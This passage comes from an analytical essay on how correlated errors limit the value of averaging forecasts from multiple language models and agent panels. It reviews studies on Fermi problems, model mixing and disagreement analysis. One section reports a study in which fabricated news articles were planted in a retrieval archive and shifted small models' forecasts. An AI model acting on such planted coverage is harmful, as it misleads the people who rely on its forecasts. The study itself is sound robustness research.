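and r is the base rate. With a base rate of 35% and a standard deviation of 0.25, this is 0.2275/0.29, or 0.78. Two random number generators would therefore look about as similar as Spiro's models. He doesn't report the base rate, but any value between 25% and 50% gives a correlation of 0.75 to 0.80.

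Skilled forecasters have the same problem. Suppose two calibrated forecasters use separate evidence, so that their forecasts are unrelated among the events that happened and among those that didn't. Their errors still correlate at 1 − s²/V, which is 0.73 in this example. Under the formula, ten such forecasters would count as 1.3. That figure is right for a plain average, which gains little because an average of moderate forecasts is also moderate. But combining their evidence with Bayes' rule would give much more accurate forecasts, so the other nine do add useful information.

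Spiro contrasts his figures with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters, from a 2014 study. The comparison would be fair only if people's errors on the same questions, calculated in the same way, had correlations that low. This is unlikely, because all the errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which tends to make them correlate.

A better calculation uses the Brier scores, average errors and correlations that Spiro published. Subtracting one model's error from another's cancels the outcome and leaves the difference between their forecasts. Calculated this way, the typical difference was about 25 percentage points between GPT-4o and Claude, and nearly 30 for the other two pairs. These differences are large for models that supposedly act as a single oracle. Averaging the three forecasts would have given a Brier score of about 0.150, compared with 0.161 for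 Claude, the best of the three. Some of the disagreement may be because one model had memorized an outcome that another hadn't.

The models did share one clear error, which was forecasting 7 to 14 points too high on average. Averaging their forecasts can't remove it, because they all err in the same direction. The correlation doesn't capture it either, because it measures only how the models' errors vary together around each model's own average.

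The formula also shows that the correlation between errors approaches 1 as forecasts become more uniform. *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026) gives an example from daily calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large US stocks from February to November 2026. In calm markets, when all three made a Buy or Sell call on the same stock, they all said Buy 97% of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, making them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters, but three programs that always printed "Buy" would have had a correlation of 1.

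The 97% also overstates how much the models agreed, because it leaves out every case in which a model output Hold. More than a quarter of DeepSeek's calls were Sells, and most of these must have come when at least one other model made no call.

### Better measures of shared error

Comparing the average forecast's score with its members' scores is the most direct way to measure how much averaging helps. Schröder and colleagues did this for the 2026 World Cup and found that averaging seven models improved on the typical model's Brier score by only 0.0047. That gain equals the variance among the forecasts, so the models typically differed from their average by about 4 to 7 percentage points on each outcome, depending on how the score is scaled. The average was well calibrated, so the models' close agreement seems to have been justified.

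A different test shows whether a second forecaster adds information. The analyst fits a weighted combination of the two forecasts to known outcomes, then checks whether it does better than the first forecast alone on questions left out of the fit. Alur and colleagues used this test on their forecasting system and market prices. On ForecastBench's market questions, the system received 87% of the weight and the combination scored slightly worse than the system alone (0.079 against 0.075), so the price added no detectable information. On more heavily traded questions, the combination beat both the system and the price. The same test would work for two agents in a panel.

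Finding shared mistakes requires a better reference than the outcome. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2014) distinguishes between estimating an outcome and estimating its underlying probability. Measuring errors against the underlying probability would remove the randomness in the outcome, which affects every forecaster's error, but nobody can observe that probability. On heavily traded questions, the market price at the time of the forecast could be a reasonable substitute.

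*TimeSeek* (2026) instead correlates the sizes of errors, ignoring whether forecasts were too high or too low. The correlations between language models and the market ranged from 0.19 to 0.41. The shared outcome affects this measure much less, but the two unrelated forecasters in the earlier example would still have a correlation of 0.25 if their forecasts averaged 35%.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions. On exam questions with three wrong options, pairs drawn from 71 models agreed 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% for random choices. More accurate models agreed more often, even when different companies had made them. This is good evidence of shared mistakes, although some wrong options may be more tempting than others. The method doesn't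 work for yes-or-no questions, because two wrong answers are always the same.

The clearest measurement of shared error comes from questions about quantities with a fixed true value. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.5 million answers to Fermi problems from 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. These problems ask for rough estimates, such as how much coffee people drank at a conference. For the typical model, about 91% of the variance in its errors was shared by all its runs on the same question, so thirty agents running that model were worth about 1.1 agents with independent errors.

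Averaging thirty runs reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%. If the runs had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%. Different models also tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. All of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but their errors were still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69 after the researchers removed that pattern.

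The answer to a Fermi problem doesn't depend on chance future events, so nearly all of this shared error must come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning, apart from a few mistakes in the answer key. That conclusion doesn't extend to Spiro's correlations. However, Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off extended reasoning and tested no leading closed models, so their figures may differ for current forecasting agents.

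### Shared news and separate evidence

Agents can also make the same mistake because they read the same articles. *The Corroboration Illusion* tests how news affects the forecasts of small open models by adding fabricated articles to a news archive and measuring how far the forecasts move. The test uses 500 ForecastBench questions, 15% of which resolved Yes.

Several fabricated articles supporting the same answer moved forecasts by well over 0.06, the average difference between two runs with the same news. The publisher named in the articles made no difference. Even adding five balanced articles raised one model's forecasts by 3.6 percentage points on average. Random changes would almost cancel out when averaged over 500 questions, so extra coverage alone seems to have made events look more likely.

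Genuine news had a similar effect. Qwen2.5-7B's average forecast was 33% without search and 49% with it, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250. With search, its forecasts averaged 20% when it had no relevant articles and 46% when it had three to five. Likely events may get more coverage, which could explain some of that difference, but the 33% and 49% averages were for the same questions. The researchers didn't measure the spread of forecasts across a panel of agents. If ten agents read these articles, their forecasts would probably rise together, so the spread wouldn't reveal the error.

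One remedy is to have the model forecast from each article separately. The researchers did this, added a forecast made without any article, and took the median. This improved the Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222, but the model still did better without search, and a constant forecast at the base rate would have scored 0.127. Separating the articles therefore removed part of the error that reading them together had introduced, which is weak evidence that the method would improve a good forecaster. The median also offers little protection when most of the articles are misleading. Keeping only one article per original source, as LEAP does, deals with repeated coverage more directly.

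Discussion can bring agents' answers closer together without reducing the error they share. In the Fermi tests, five agents saw each other's estimates and revised their own twice, which cut their spread by 93% but left their shared error almost unchanged. In a second experiment, agents that saw only their own previous answer gained at least as much accuracy as those that saw each other's, and their spread increased. Anyone who wants to use the spread should therefore record it before the agents communicate.

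### Mixing models

Using different models reduces error correlation more reliably than changing the settings of a single model. Begin and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models. At those correlations, ten runs of one model are worth about 1.4 independent agents, while ten different models are worth about 2.2. Giving copies of one model different roles, such as skeptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 without reducing accuracy. Running the copies at different temperatures lowered the correlation by about as much but reduced accuracy by 4.4 percentage points.

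Making agents' forecasts less correlated doesn't always improve their average. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models, the spread more than quadrupled, but the error of a ten-agent average changed by at most about 1%. Mixing five models of similar accuracy helped more, cutting the error by 6.6% compared with separate panels of each model, but the mixture was no better than a panel of the best of the five. They scored 4,928 mixtures of their 15 models, and none significantly beat a panel of the single most accurate model. Mixing is therefore most useful when someone doesn't know in advance which model is best.

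The results were more favorable on real events. Aitchison and colleagues measured how much models' forecasts differed from each other, which avoids the shared-outcome problem. They then removed each model in turn from the best combination of five forecasts and searched for the best replacement. On their scale, a constant forecast of 50% scores 0 and perfect forecasts score 100. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points, although it was only the third-best model on its own. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. The size of these differences is uncertain because the study used 113 questions and gave no confidence intervals.

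### Analyzing the agents' reasons

Two panels with the same split vote may disagree for very different reasons. In one, the minority may have found a fact that the others missed, while in the other it may have made an error in arithmetic. Jiang (2026), in *DISCOUQ*, uses this information to estimate whether the majority is right. Five agents, all Qwen3.5-27B with different roles, answered 2,750 questions with known answers. The method has three steps:

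1. When the agents disagree, the model reads their reasoning and rates how much evidence they share, whether the minority offers new information, and how strong its argument is.
2. It also rates how certain the majority sounds and how complex the reasoning is, and identifies the stage at which the agents' reasoning diverges.
3. A logistic regression, fitted to questions with known answers, converts the ratings and the vote into a probability that the majority is right.

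| Method | AUC | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of votes for the majority | 0.770 | 0.084 |
| A model reads all the reasoning and gives its own answer and confidence | 0.791 | 0.098 |
| Regression on the rated reasons | 0.802 | 0.036 |

The regression improved the ranking only slightly over the vote share. It improved calibration much more, but that comparison isn't quite fair, because only the regression was fitted to known answers. Recalibrating the vote share in the same way might close much of the gap. The regression did carry over well to new question sets, with an average AUC of 0.802 when Jiang fitted it on three sets and tested it on a fourth.

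The method does little to catch false agreement because it analyzes the agents' reasons only when they disagree. All five agents gave the same answer on about 41% of the questions. Among the unanimous answers in one set, the AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.59, only a little better than guessing. The supervisor in the AIA Forecaster has a similar limitation, since it looks for evidence on the points where agents differ.

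Jiang also replaced two of the five agents with Llama 3.1 8B. The mixed team disagreed less often, but its vote share better predicted whether the majority was right. The AUC rose from 0.80 to 0.88 on TruthfulQA and from 0.65 to 0.68 on a set of yes-or-no questions that require several steps of reasoning. This suggests that agreement between different models is stronger evidence that an answer is right than agreement between copies of one model, but the test covered only one mix of models and did not include forecasts of future events.
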